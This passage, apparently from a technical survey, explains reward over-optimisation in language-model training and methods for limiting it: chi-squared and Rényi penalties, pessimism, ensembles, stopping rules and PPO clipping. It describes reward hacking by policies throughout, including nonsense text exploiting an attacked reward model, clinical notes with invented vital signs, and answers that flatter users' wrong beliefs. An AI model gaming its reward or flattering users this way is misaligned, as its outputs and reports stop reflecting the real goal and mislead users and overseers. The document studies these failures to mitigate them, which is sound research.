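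Best-of-n must meet a harder condition because it depends on the largest ratio. It needs about 10,000 draws to find one of the excellent responses 1% of the time. With continuous scores, its χ² divergence is (n−1)²/(2n−1), or about 5,000 for 10,000 draws, so the proxy can overstate the gain from best-of-n by up to 71s.

*Inference-time pessimism*, which Huang and colleagues analyse in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), also draws many responses, but it picks one at random, weighted according to a χ² penalty, rather than always returning the top one. The extra draws can then help find good responses without putting all the probability on the response the proxy overrates most.

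### Rényi divergences and heavier tails

KL and χ² belong to a family called *Rényi divergences*, which have an order α above 1:

D_α(π ‖ π₀) = [1/(α − 1)] log Σ π₀(y) [π(y)/π₀(y)]^α

The Rényi divergence D_α becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1. At α = 2 it is log(1 + χ²), and as α goes to infinity it becomes the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, which a quantilizer caps. Higher orders respond more strongly to large ratios. Zhang and colleagues show that the best policy under a limit on D_α assigns zero probability to responses that score below a threshold and multiplies the probability of the others by (score − threshold)^(1/(α−1)), up to a constant. At order 2 this multiplier rises linearly with the score. At very high orders it is almost flat above the threshold, so the policy approaches a quantilizer.

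They also prove that limiting the Rényi divergence D_α limits the proxy gain if the chance of a score above t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some positive θ. When θ = ½, a KL limit does not bound the gain, while the Rényi bound grows roughly with the square of the permitted divergence. The Rényi bound does not approach zero as the permitted divergence does, and it doesn't show that the true reward improves.

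Power-law tails are too heavy for this theorem, but Hölder's inequality, a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz, covers many of them. The inequality requires the average of |score|^(α/(α−1)) to be finite, where α is the order of the divergence. For a tail that falls as t⁻³, any order above 1.5 is enough, which is why χ² worked in the earlier example. A tail that falls as t⁻² requires an order above 2.

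Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model. They raised the reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping the sign, which preserved the ranking of responses but made the tails of the score distribution much heavier. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10 instead, it typically rose and levelled off.

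The researchers used the same coefficient for every order of Rényi divergence. Because the divergence never falls as the order rises, the higher-order penalties were also stronger, and part of their advantage may come from stopping the policy earlier. The researchers acknowledge that the heavy tails were artificial.

A second experiment attacked the reward model to produce extreme scores. The policy learned to generate token sequences that earned high rewards even when the text was nonsense. Under KL, the attacked model's score kept rising while a separate reward model's score eventually fell. With orders 2 and 4, both scores tended to rise together and then stabilise.

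### A robot that checks its own search

*Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) tested χ² regularisation on simulated robots that plan by search. At each step, the robot generates 256 random variations of a plan from a policy cloned from earlier behaviour. A reward model learned from comparisons scores each variation, and the robot executes the first action of their weighted average. A *temperature* λ, which corresponds to 1/β, determines how strongly the weights favour high scores. The paper compared χ² weights with the usual exponential weights, which are equivalent to a KL penalty.

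They also derived a way to set the temperature. If the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of σ across the variations, the guaranteed gain is the proxy gain minus σ√χ². Near any given policy, this penalty acts like an ordinary χ² penalty with λ = σ/√χ². The guarantee is therefore highest when

λ√χ² = σ

The robot can calculate the left-hand side from its own weights and lower the temperature until the two sides are equal. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no search is guaranteed to produce an improvement.

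The robot has no access to σ, so the researchers estimated it by ranking the two variations in each of 100 pairs of the robot's own variations and checking how often the scorer's rankings matched theirs. If scores and true returns are jointly normal, 75% agreement implies a correlation of 0.71 between them, so σ is 0.71 times the standard deviation of the scores.

The table compares average true returns. "Hard search" uses a very low fixed temperature, and the calibrated version sets its temperature from 100 pairs ranked by true return.

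| | Cloned policy | Hard search, exponential | Hard search, χ² | Calibrated χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 412 | 262 | 364 | 357 |
| Hopper (hopping) | 502 | 356 | 303 | 539 |
| Drawer, synthetic labels | 898 | 504 | 480 | 840 |
| Drawer, human labels | 898 | 216 | 211 | 852 |
| Sliding a plate | 1,111 | 436 | 448 | 959 |

At a fixed temperature, χ² weights helped little on the drawer and plate tasks. With human labels, the robot never opened the drawer under hard search with either kind of weight. Bakshi and Bose found that the two kinds gave similar true returns at the same KL divergence, so χ² weights helped mainly by keeping the robot closer to the cloned plan. This suggests that, in these tasks, the amount of optimisation matters more than the choice of divergence.

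The calibrated version completed the drawer and plate tasks in every run, but it beat the cloned policy only on Hopper. Part of the loss came from averaging noisy variations, which lowered the drawer return to 852 even without search. On a window-opening task, search helped, and the calibrated version lost some of the benefit.

Calibration also depends on who ranks the pairs. When the person who labelled the scorer's training data also ranked the pairs, the robot relied too much on the scorer and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With another person's rankings, it succeeded in all 10. Measuring accuracy on held-out comparisons could not replace this check. One drawer scorer matched 88% of held-out labels, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true returns across the robot's own variations.

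### What the extra strictness costs

A χ² divergence can depend almost entirely on responses that a sample does not contain. In the heavy-tailed example, 100 responses from the policy have a 90% chance of including none from the rare set. The estimated χ² is then about zero, although the true value is 10¹². The KL estimate from the same sample is off by only 0.035 nats. Laidlaw and colleagues discarded the highest and lowest 1% of the ratios to keep their χ² estimates stable. That procedure would miss this policy's large χ² however many responses they drew, because only 0.1% of its responses come from the rare set.

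Another difficulty is that χ² divergence can grow very quickly with the length of a response. Suppose a policy slightly changes each of 1,000 independent word choices, with a χ² divergence of 0.02 and a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats per word. The KL divergences add up to about 10 nats, but the factors 1 + χ² multiply, so the χ² divergence of the whole response is about 400 million. A strict limit on χ² could therefore rule out harmless changes of style.

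The χ² guarantee is also more cautious than the KL guarantee when the errors have light tails. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the KL bound deducts 3.4s from the proxy gain of best-of-1,000, while the χ² bound deducts 22s. The two bounds are nearly equal for small changes to the policy, but after heavy optimisation the χ² bound will often guarantee no true gain. Designers who are confident that the errors have light tails therefore get a more useful guarantee from KL.

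Neither penalty can make up for a reference policy that rarely behaves well. If the reference policy finds the right solution once in a million attempts, a policy that always uses that solution has a χ² divergence of about a million, and the bound deducts 1,000 × s. Designers need either a better reference policy or a proxy that is reliable on the behaviour the optimiser produces. Bakshi and Bose tried the latter by using half of their 500 drawer labels on the planner's own behaviour, which raised the return from hard search from 504 to 834 without changing the penalty.

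## Does assuming the worst about the reward help?

Assuming the worst helps when a response has a high proxy score but little evidence behind it, though not when every plausible interpretation of the evidence contains the same mistake. The penalties considered so far mostly ignore how much evidence there is. The adversary implied by a KL penalty, for example, may alter any reward within its budget, even one that thousands of comparisons support. *Pessimism* limits the adversary to rewards that fit the comparisons, so the policy is cautious mainly where comparisons are scarce.

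Pessimism follows a max-min rule. Designers keep every reward function that is reasonably consistent with the data, find each policy's average reward under the function least favourable to it, and choose the policy for which this average is highest.

### A high estimate with little support

Suppose people have compared responses A and B with a third, C, whose score is fixed at 0. A won 4 of its 5 comparisons and B won 700 of its 1,000. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, each response's best-fitting score is the logarithm of its ratio of wins to losses. A pessimistic method keeps every score under which the observed results are at least e⁻² (about 14%) as likely as under the best-fitting score.

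| | Wins | Best-fitting score | Lowest plausible score | Highest plausible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 4 of 5 | 1.39 | −0.56 | 4.4 |
| Response B | 700 of 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.99 |

Plain fitting chooses A. Pessimism chooses B, because five comparisons cannot rule out that people like A less than C.

A may still be the better response, but the risk grows when there are many responses like it. Of a thousand responses that people like exactly as much as C, about 31 would win all five of their comparisons by luck. Plain fitting would give each of these an infinite score and prefer it to B, which is the optimiser's curse again. Designers need a wider margin when there are this many options. If they count every score with a relative likelihood of at least e⁻⁷ (about one in 1,100) as plausible, a response with five wins out of five has a lowest plausible score of −1.12, while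 B's is still 0.59.

### When more data do not rescue plain fitting

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that a policy that maximises the fitted reward can remain worse than a pessimistic one however much data there is. In their four-action example, the maximising policy loses at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons above one. With high probability, the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

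More data may not help if they cover the wrong responses. Suppose only one of the n comparisons involves A, and A's true score is −1, so that A beats C 27% of the time. In 27% of datasets, A wins its only comparison, and plain fitting gives it the highest score allowed. Choosing A instead of B then loses 1.85 points, so the average loss is about 0.5 whatever the value of n. A single win is compatible with a score as low as −1.9, so the pessimistic policy still chooses B.

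In the model Zhu and colleagues analyse, the reward is a weighted sum of known features of a response. For a language model, these features could be the numbers the network computes just before its final layer. The plausible weights form an ellipsoid around the fitted weights, which is longer in directions that the comparisons tested less. A policy's worst-case reward is its fitted reward minus a penalty, which is larger when the policy favours responses whose features the comparisons hardly tested.

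The penalty needs a baseline because comparisons show only differences between rewards. If two responses have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparing them gives no information about the weight of the first feature, which is the same in both. With no baseline, the penalty could grow without limit even if people had compared these two responses thousands of times. Zhu and colleagues suggest subtracting the most common feature vector in the data.

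As with the χ² methods, the guarantee requires the data to cover a good policy, but not every policy. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, for problems with a given level of coverage, no method can improve on the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor.

These results assume that the features are fixed and the true reward is some weighted sum of them. Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward model is a neural network. They suggest approximations, including a penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model, and see their analysis as justifying such penalties.

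### Turning the adversary into an imitation loss

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, found a version of the max-min rule that is easy to apply to language models. It has no strict boundary between plausible and implausible rewards. Instead, the adversary incurs a cost for fitting the comparisons badly. For each policy π, the adversary chooses the reward function r that minimises

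L(r) + η [average r under π − average r under a baseline − (1/β) KL(π ‖ π₀)]

L(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons, and η determines how much the adversary will worsen the fit to lower the policy's score. The baseline is again necessary because comparisons only give information about differences in reward. Training maximises this minimum over policies.

The derivation starts by letting the adversary choose before the policy does, which leaves the solution unchanged if the class of reward functions is suitably regular. Once r is fixed, choosing the policy is the ordinary regularised problem, whose highest value is (1/β) log Z. The adversary must therefore minimise

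L(r) + η [(1/β) log Z − average r under the baseline]

Next, write the reward in terms of its best policy, as DPO does: r(y) = (1/β) log [π(y)/π₀(y)] + (1/β) log Z. The two log Z terms cancel. Apart from a constant, this leaves

DPO loss + (η/β) × average of −log π(y) over the baseline responses

The second term is the usual loss for training a model to imitate examples. If the baseline consists of the preferred responses in the data, developers only need to train with DPO plus an imitation loss on those responses. Liu and colleagues call the method *regularised preference optimisation*, or RPO.

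They illustrate the effect with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the only comparison prefers a to b. DPO's loss is lowest when b has zero probability, and any split of the rest between a and c gives the same loss. A policy can therefore have the lowest possible loss and still choose c, the worst response, half the time, as in the earlier example of a response missing from the data. Adding the imitation loss, −log π(a), moves all the probability to a. Changing DPO's β would not do this, because β only changes how strongly each pair affects the policy, while the imitation loss also changes the direction of training.

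Liu and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy can fall short of any competitor that the data cover well. The bound shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons, but it contains the factor (1 + exp(R))², where R is the largest possible reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 5, the shortfall can never exceed 5, but the bound at 95% confidence stays above 5 until N passes 20 million, even with perfect coverage. The theorem explains why the imitation loss might help, but it gives no useful guarantee for datasets of ordinary size.

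The experiments compared RPO with DPO on two models of about 7 billion parameters. On 150 test prompts per model, GPT-4 preferred the RPO responses 56% of the time for one model and 54% for the other. The standard error for 150 comparisons is about 4 percentage points, so neither result is clearly better than chance. RPO also scored slightly higher on two public chat benchmarks, for example 7.38 against 7.28 out of 10 on MT-Bench for one model.

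Liu and colleagues also report that DPO made the preferred responses less probable during training, and that RPO reduced this effect. They interpret the drop in probability as over-optimisation. RPO's imitation loss directly rewards a high probability for those responses, so a smaller drop would be expected even if the policy's other responses had not improved.

### Ensembles of reward models

Another approximation is to train several reward models and treat them as a small sample of the plausible reward functions. In 2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compared three ways of combining their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The following example uses five models and subtracts half the variance.

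| | Scores from the five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response X | 9, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| Response Y | 3, 3, 2.5, 2, 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.4 |

The mean favours X because one model gives it a very high score. The other two rules favour Y.

Taking the minimum for each response is more cautious than the max-min rule, which scores the whole policy with a single reward function. If one model scores a policy's answers to two prompts 4 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 4, the policy averages 2 under either model but 0 if each answer receives its lower score.

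The researchers used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and ensembles of five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. They drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt for best-of-n. With proxies of 44 million parameters, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over a single proxy when the labels were clean and by about 75% when they were noisy. The minimum and the variance penalty prevented over-optimisation in both cases, but the mean did not when the labels were noisy.

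In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. With a single proxy, eliminating over-optimisation required a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score. Increasing the ensemble from four members to five usually helped little.

Randomly reversed labels are a favourable test for ensembles because the errors they cause differ from model to model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human preferences about summaries and assistant replies, as well as a task that scored summaries for factual consistency. The researchers pretrained five language models of each size with different random seeds and fine-tuned each five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

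These models were about equally accurate on held-out data, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they gave different scores to the responses that optimisation selected. On the two preference tasks, two models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses highest out of 16 more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run were more likely to score the same responses too highly, so ensembles of models from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles of models that differed only in fine-tuning. Both kinds of ensemble worked better than single models.

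Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum score across reward models worked less well than taking the mean, the median or the mean minus the standard deviation. They also noted that the zero point of each model's Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary, so a model whose scores all run high would never supply the minimum, even for a response it scored far below its own average. They prevented this by training each model so that its scores for the two responses in a pair summed to nearly zero.

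No ensemble removed the errors that its members shared. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. If half the variance of each model's error is common to all the models, averaging five models lowers the error variance by 40%, and no number of models can lower it by more than 50%. The common half does not show up in the disagreement between the models, so penalising disagreement does not affect it.

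Pretraining five separate reward models also takes a lot of compute. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) argues for an uncertainty estimate that needs less compute and that developers can add to any trained reward model. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), other researchers have built ensembles from one shared network with either several output layers or several small trainable additions, and found the additions more effective against reward hacking. But these ensembles save compute by sharing most of the network, so their members probably share more errors too.

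### Can cautious training make later training riskier?

Developers sometimes train a policy offline, on a fixed dataset, and then online, on rewards for its own new responses. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that policies that stayed close to their reference in the offline stage were less safe online.

A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with DPO at three levels of conservatism, 0.31, 1.00 and 2.38, where a higher number keeps the policy closer to its reference. Each resulting policy was then trained online against the mean score of three smaller reward models. The prompts were school mathematics problems, and the true objective was the share of correct answers. Measured cumulative damage rose with conservatism, from 31.1 at the lowest level to 43.0 at the middle level and 145.8 at the highest.

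Sahoo and colleagues propose that conservative training makes a policy's responses less varied, so they fall in a narrow region where the reward models disagree, and that online training quickly exploits this disagreement. The average disagreement rose with conservatism, from 1.80 to 2.03 and then 2.09.

The rest of the evidence for this mechanism is weak. The three policies had almost the same entropy, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative one became slightly more random during online training. Its responses were also closer to the reward models' training data than the other policies' responses were. According to the main text, entropy falls as conservatism increases, but the proof in the appendix has the opposite conclusion.

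The measure of damage is a more serious problem. Sahoo and colleagues divide the proxy reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtract the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and add up only the positive differences. To avoid dividing by zero, they add about 0.0000001 to each starting value. The difference was mostly negative, and for the least conservative policy it reached −3 million. An accuracy of 36% divided by that constant is 3 million, so this policy may have started with a measured accuracy of zero. If so, the measure would show almost no damage whenever the policy solved any problem, and the policy's low total would be an artefact of the calculation.

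The online penalty also became stronger with the level of conservatism, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of offline training. It also had only three levels and no error bars, and three unrelated numbers would appear in increasing order one time in six. Sahoo and colleagues call for tests with more levels and other models. The experiment doesn't establish that a cautious start can make later training riskier, but the idea remains plausible, since Wolf and colleagues found that policies with little variety had trouble recovering from over-optimisation.

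The experiment also concerns closeness to a reference policy, not pessimism about rewards. Online training used the mean of the reward models' scores with no penalty for disagreement between them, although such a penalty had reduced over-optimisation in the earlier ensemble experiments.

### Where to spend expensive labels

Worst-case reasoning can also help designers decide which responses to check. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, consider a cheap automated judge that designers can correct with a small number of expert labels before training a policy against it. If experts label ordinary responses from the reference policy, they will seldom see the ones that the judge overrates, and training will then make those responses common.

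The final policy's shortfall is at most β/2 times the variance of the corrected judge's remaining error on the labelled kind of response, times a coverage factor. The coverage factor is the largest ratio, across all responses and all policies that training might produce, of a response's probability under the policy to its probability of being selected for labelling. Designers do not know the true reward, so they consider every reward function within a certain distance of the judge.

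Suppose two reward functions are possible. Training on one would produce a policy that gives response A 90% of the time and response B 10%, and training on the other would reverse these figures. Labelling responses from the first policy gives a coverage factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9, because B is rare under that policy but could become common. The *envelope* takes the highest probability each response could reach, which is 0.9 for both, and scales these to add up to one. It therefore selects A and B half the time each, which lowers the factor to 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. No selection rule can give a lower factor, because the highest probabilities add up to 1.8 while the selection probabilities add up to only 1.

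Dandapanthula and colleagues derive a formula for the envelope that depends only on the policy trained against the uncorrected judge. The formula reweights that policy's responses in favour of the rarer ones. To help find the judge's errors, designers can train this over-optimised policy, draw responses from it and accept each with a probability that depends on how rare it is.

In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. An automated judge rewarded complete notes, even when they included invented vital signs. The researchers labelled eight notes, revised the judge's instructions, and then trained the model against the revised judge.

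| | Untrained model | Labels on ordinary notes | Labels on envelope notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality score, from 0 to 1 | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

Envelope labels prevented most of the harm, but the quality score was only 0.007 higher than before training. A stronger language model, rather than physicians, provided both the labels and the quality scores, so the result shows agreement with that model and not with medical experts.

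The other experiment used trivia questions on which a user had expressed a wrong belief. The model could give either the correct answer or the user's answer, and the judge rewarded agreeing with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation and 37.7% after. The error rate was still above 33% with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, but fell to 2.1% with 256 envelope labels.

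However, there were only 116 possible answers, and random selection often picked the same one again. Designers could have labelled every answer once with fewer than half of the 256 labels. Envelope sampling is more useful when there are too many possible responses to list, but designers then have to assume that the true reward is close enough to the judge. Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption typically cannot be verified.

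### The price of caution

Pessimism works best when the proxy's errors come from a shortage of data and the data cover at least one good policy. Even then, it can reject a better response. If people really prefer A to C 80% of the time in the opening example, choosing B loses 0.54 points on every decision, and the mistake will continue unless more data are collected. About 50 comparisons with the same win rate would be enough for the pessimistic rule to switch to A. When a policy will make many decisions, the points lost through caution are likely to outweigh the expense of collecting those comparisons.

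Designers can also make a policy too cautious by keeping reward functions that the data have practically ruled out. If they kept every score with a relative likelihood of at least e⁻¹⁰⁰, B's lowest score would fall below zero despite its 700 wins. The rule would then choose C, which people like less than B.

Pessimism can backfire when raters share a bias. Suppose answer B flatters the user, while answer A is honest but of a kind raters have seldom seen. Plain fitting chooses A, but pessimism chooses B because many raters have approved of it. More labels from the same raters would narrow the range of plausible scores for B and make flattery look even safer. The models in an ensemble trained on those labels would all score B highly, so a penalty on disagreement would not help either. To find this error, designers need labels from people who judge differently, such as experts who check whether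 the answers are true.

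## What restrains a policy when no penalty is added?

Even without a penalty on deviation, training can keep a policy near its starting point by stopping early, learning only from the policy's own responses, or taking small steps. Only stopping early limits how far the policy can move in total. The other two affect which solution it reaches and how quickly.

### When to stop

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty acted like early stopping, but designers who cannot measure the true objective still need to know when to stop. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a stopping rule from the geometry of the agent's options. They describe each policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the agent takes each action in each state. The attainable lists form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and each corner corresponds to a policy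 that never acts at random. A policy's average reward is the sum of each frequency times its reward, so it changes at a constant rate along any straight line through the polytope.

Suppose a robot divides its time between cleaning a kitchen, cleaning a bedroom and standing idle. The proxy gives these activities 3, 1 and 0 points, but their true values are 1, 2 and 0. The possible divisions of time form a triangle. Training starts from an equal split and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

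| | Kitchen | Bedroom | Idle | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.33 | 1.00 |
| Edge of the triangle | 75% | 25% | 0% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| End | 100% | 0% | 0% | 3.00 | 1.00 |

At first the robot gains kitchen time mostly by idling less, which also raises the true value. Once it has no idle time left, it has reached an edge of the triangle and can raise the proxy only by giving up bedroom time, so the true value falls. In general, if the angle between the two rewards is below 90° and training starts inside the polytope, the first stretch of training always raises the true reward. Each time the path meets a new face it has to turn, and moving in the new direction may lower the true reward.

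A limit on the angle between the rewards, θ, gives the stopping rule. Let φ be the angle between the proxy and the direction of travel. The true reward may then be as much as θ + φ away from the direction of travel, and it falls if that angle exceeds 90°. The proxy rises at its steepest possible rate multiplied by cos φ, so designers should stop before the first stretch on which

proxy gain / distance < sin θ × steepest possible rate

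In the example, the proxy gains 2.16 points per unit of distance on the first stretch, the steepest possible rate, and 1.41 along the edge. The angle between the rewards is 71°, which gives a threshold of 2.04. The rate along the edge is below this, so the robot stops when it reaches the edge, where the true value peaks. If designers knew that the angle was at most 40°, the threshold would be 1.39 and the robot could safely continue along the edge.

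Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, such as grids, trees and random decision processes with up to 512 states. They drew pairs of random rewards, treated one as the true reward and blended the two to make proxies of varying accuracy. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This never happened with the stopping rule, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops training as soon as any reward within the angle would fall, even if most would still rise.

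The researchers generated both rewards, so they knew the angle between them. Designers would have to estimate it, for example by asking experts to judge some of the agent's behaviour. If their estimate is too low, the rule may give no protection. The rule suits cases where a decline would be much worse than a missed improvement.

### Choosing n in best-of-n

With best-of-n, designers control optimisation by choosing n. Suppose a response's true value equals its percentile on the proxy, except that the top 1% of responses are exploits worth nothing. The average true value is then

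n/(n+1) × 0.99ⁿ⁺¹

This is 0.49 for one sample, 0.81 for ten and 0.36 for a hundred. The best n is roughly one divided by the square root of the fraction of exploits, so it would be about 100 if one response in 10,000 were an exploit.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, give a general condition. Let t(u) be the average true value of responses at percentile u. Best-of-n selects percentile u with density n uⁿ⁻¹, and setting the derivative of the average true value with respect to n to zero gives

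∫ t(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

Their algorithm, HedgeTune, solves this equation numerically, using a sample of responses that have both proxy and true scores.

They also state a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative true reward, the average true value has at most one peak or trough as n grows. The theorem is too general. Suppose responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles and those in the top 0.1% are worth 1, and all others are worth 0. The average true value rises to 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 at n = 44 and recovers to 0.63 at n = 1,000. The equation then has two solutions, one of which is the trough. There is only one peak if t(u) rises and then falls, which is probably the common case, but designers should check the whole curve.

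In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues used proxies with 44 million parameters to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, with a larger reward model as the true objective. Where over-optimisation occurred, they could find the n with the highest true score. They also tested *soft best-of-n*, which draws n responses and picks one at random, with probabilities that rise exponentially with the proxy score. With a well-chosen temperature, its true score reached the same peak and did not decline at larger n.

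The calibration needs true scores for the responses that heavy selection would favour. If one response in 10,000 is an exploit, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none, and the algorithm would then recommend far too large an n. A pessimistic selection rule may make the exact choice of n matter less. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as n increased under ordinary best-of-n, but kept improving under a pessimistic version.

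### Learning from the policy's own responses

Training is *on-policy* if the policy learns from responses it has just produced. In supervised fine-tuning, the policy instead learns to imitate responses from another source. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) argues that on-policy training tends to find solutions close to the starting policy.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B. The starting policy gives A 40% of the time, B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. If training keeps only the correct responses and preserves their proportions, the new policy gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is log 2, or 0.69 nats. If the policy instead imitates a teacher who always answers B, it is also always correct, but its divergence is log 10, or 2.3 nats.

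In this example, a policy that is always correct must have a divergence of at least 0.69 nats from the starting policy. If the starting policy is correct with probability p, the divergence of an always-correct policy is log(1/p) plus its divergence from the starting policy's distribution over correct answers. The second term is zero only when the policy keeps the correct answers in their original proportions.

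Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, training with a reward of 0 or 1 converges to this closest solution. Their proof treats training as repeatedly reweighting the policy's responses and fitting the policy to the result. Ordinary gradient steps can give a different result. If the policy in the example has one adjustable score per answer, gradient ascent makes the probability of A, the more common correct answer, grow faster. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, A makes up 97% of the correct answers instead of 80%. The policy is still much closer to its starting point than the policy that imitated the teacher.

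In their main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter language model without a KL penalty on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. Reinforcement learning hardly affected the model's scores on unrelated benchmarks, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially for the same improvement on the new task. KL divergence on the new task predicted the loss of earlier abilities, explaining 96% of the variation in a toy image task and 71% in the language model experiments.

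They also compared four training methods on the chemistry task to find the cause. The two on-policy methods moved the model less than the two offline ones, whether or not they also learned from wrong answers. In the toy task, supervised fine-tuning on the correct labels closest to the starting policy caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so forgetting depends on the solution the model reaches, not the algorithm.

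The study examined forgetting and did not test whether on-policy training protects against a flawed proxy. With a reward of 0 or 1, the solution closest to the starting policy is a quantilizer whose q is the starting policy's success rate. If the starting policy passes an automatic check half the time, no response becomes more than twice as likely, so a one-in-a-million exploit rises to at most two in a million. But if it passes only once in 10,000 attempts, and half of those passes exploit a flaw in the check, the new policy exploits the flaw half the time.

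With a reward model that gives graded scores, the bias offers even less protection. A policy gets the highest average score by always giving the top-scoring response, so if only one response has the top score, there are no equally good solutions to choose between. Rare exploits are harder for on-policy training to find, but the policies in Gao's reinforcement learning experiments learned from their own responses and still over-optimised.

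### Why small steps do not limit the total distance

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, limits each update by *clipping*. It collects a batch of responses from the current policy and makes several updates with them. For each token, it divides the token's current probability by its probability when it was generated. A token stops contributing to the update once this ratio rises above about 1.2 if training is reinforcing the token, or falls below about 0.8 if training is discouraging it.

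The limit applies to one batch, and the next batch starts from the updated policy. A token's probability can therefore grow by 20% per batch, rising from 0.1% to nearly 100% after 38 batches. The limit also applies to each token separately. If every token in a 100-token response became 1.2 times as likely, the whole response would become about 80 million times as likely in a single batch.

Clipping does not strictly enforce even this limit. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) points out that clipping removes a token's own contribution to the update, but updates from other tokens can still push its ratio further beyond the limit. On almost all the paper's benchmark control tasks, ratios exceeded 4, although the limit was 1.2. The paper also proves that the KL divergence can be infinite even when the sampled action's ratio is within the limit, because another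 action's probability can drop to zero. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) shows that bounding the ratios would at least bound the *total variation*, the share of probability that moves between actions.

The learning rate may matter more than clipping in restraining a policy. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) reports that successive policies stayed close together on eight simulated control tasks without clipping, as long as the learning rate was small.

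Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that probability ratios are a poor measure for language models, which choose among a very large number of tokens. Raising a token's probability from 0.001% to 0.1% gives a ratio of 100, which triggers clipping, although hardly any probability moves. Lowering another token's probability from 99% to 80% moves 19% of the total, but the ratio is 0.81, within the usual limits. So they limit an estimate of the total variation or KL divergence at each token instead.

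This is a sensible way to keep training stable, but it may weaken protection against a flawed proxy. A quantilizer's guarantee depends on probability ratios, and it prevents a hundredfold increase in the probability of a rare response. The theory behind limits on step size guarantees that the reward used in training will improve. When that reward is a proxy, smaller steps make its optimisation more reliable, which can also make over-optimisation more reliable.

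A KL penalty also stops limiting how far the policy moves in total if trainers keep replacing the reference policy with the current one. Each round multiplies a response's probability by exp(β × reward), up to a constant, so four complete rounds at β = 2.2 lead to the same policy as one round at β = 8.8. In the earlier example with rewards of 1 and 0, the odds are nine to one after the first round and about 6,600 to one after the fourth. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues prove the general result in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Yet when they trained a small model to write summaries, resetting the reference policy gave better results than any fixed KL penalty they tried, including weak ones, which they attribute to where training settles after each reset.

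### Avoiding sharp peaks in the proxy

Ackermann and colleagues suggest that exploits tend to be sharp peaks in the proxy reward, where a slight change to the policy lowers the score a lot. They therefore penalise the steepness of the proxy instead of distance from a reference policy. Training maximises

E[r(y)] − γ × (length of the gradient)²

where the gradient measures how quickly the average proxy reward changes as the policy's parameters change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. This steers training towards flat regions. The policy can go as far as it likes if the proxy changes gradually there.

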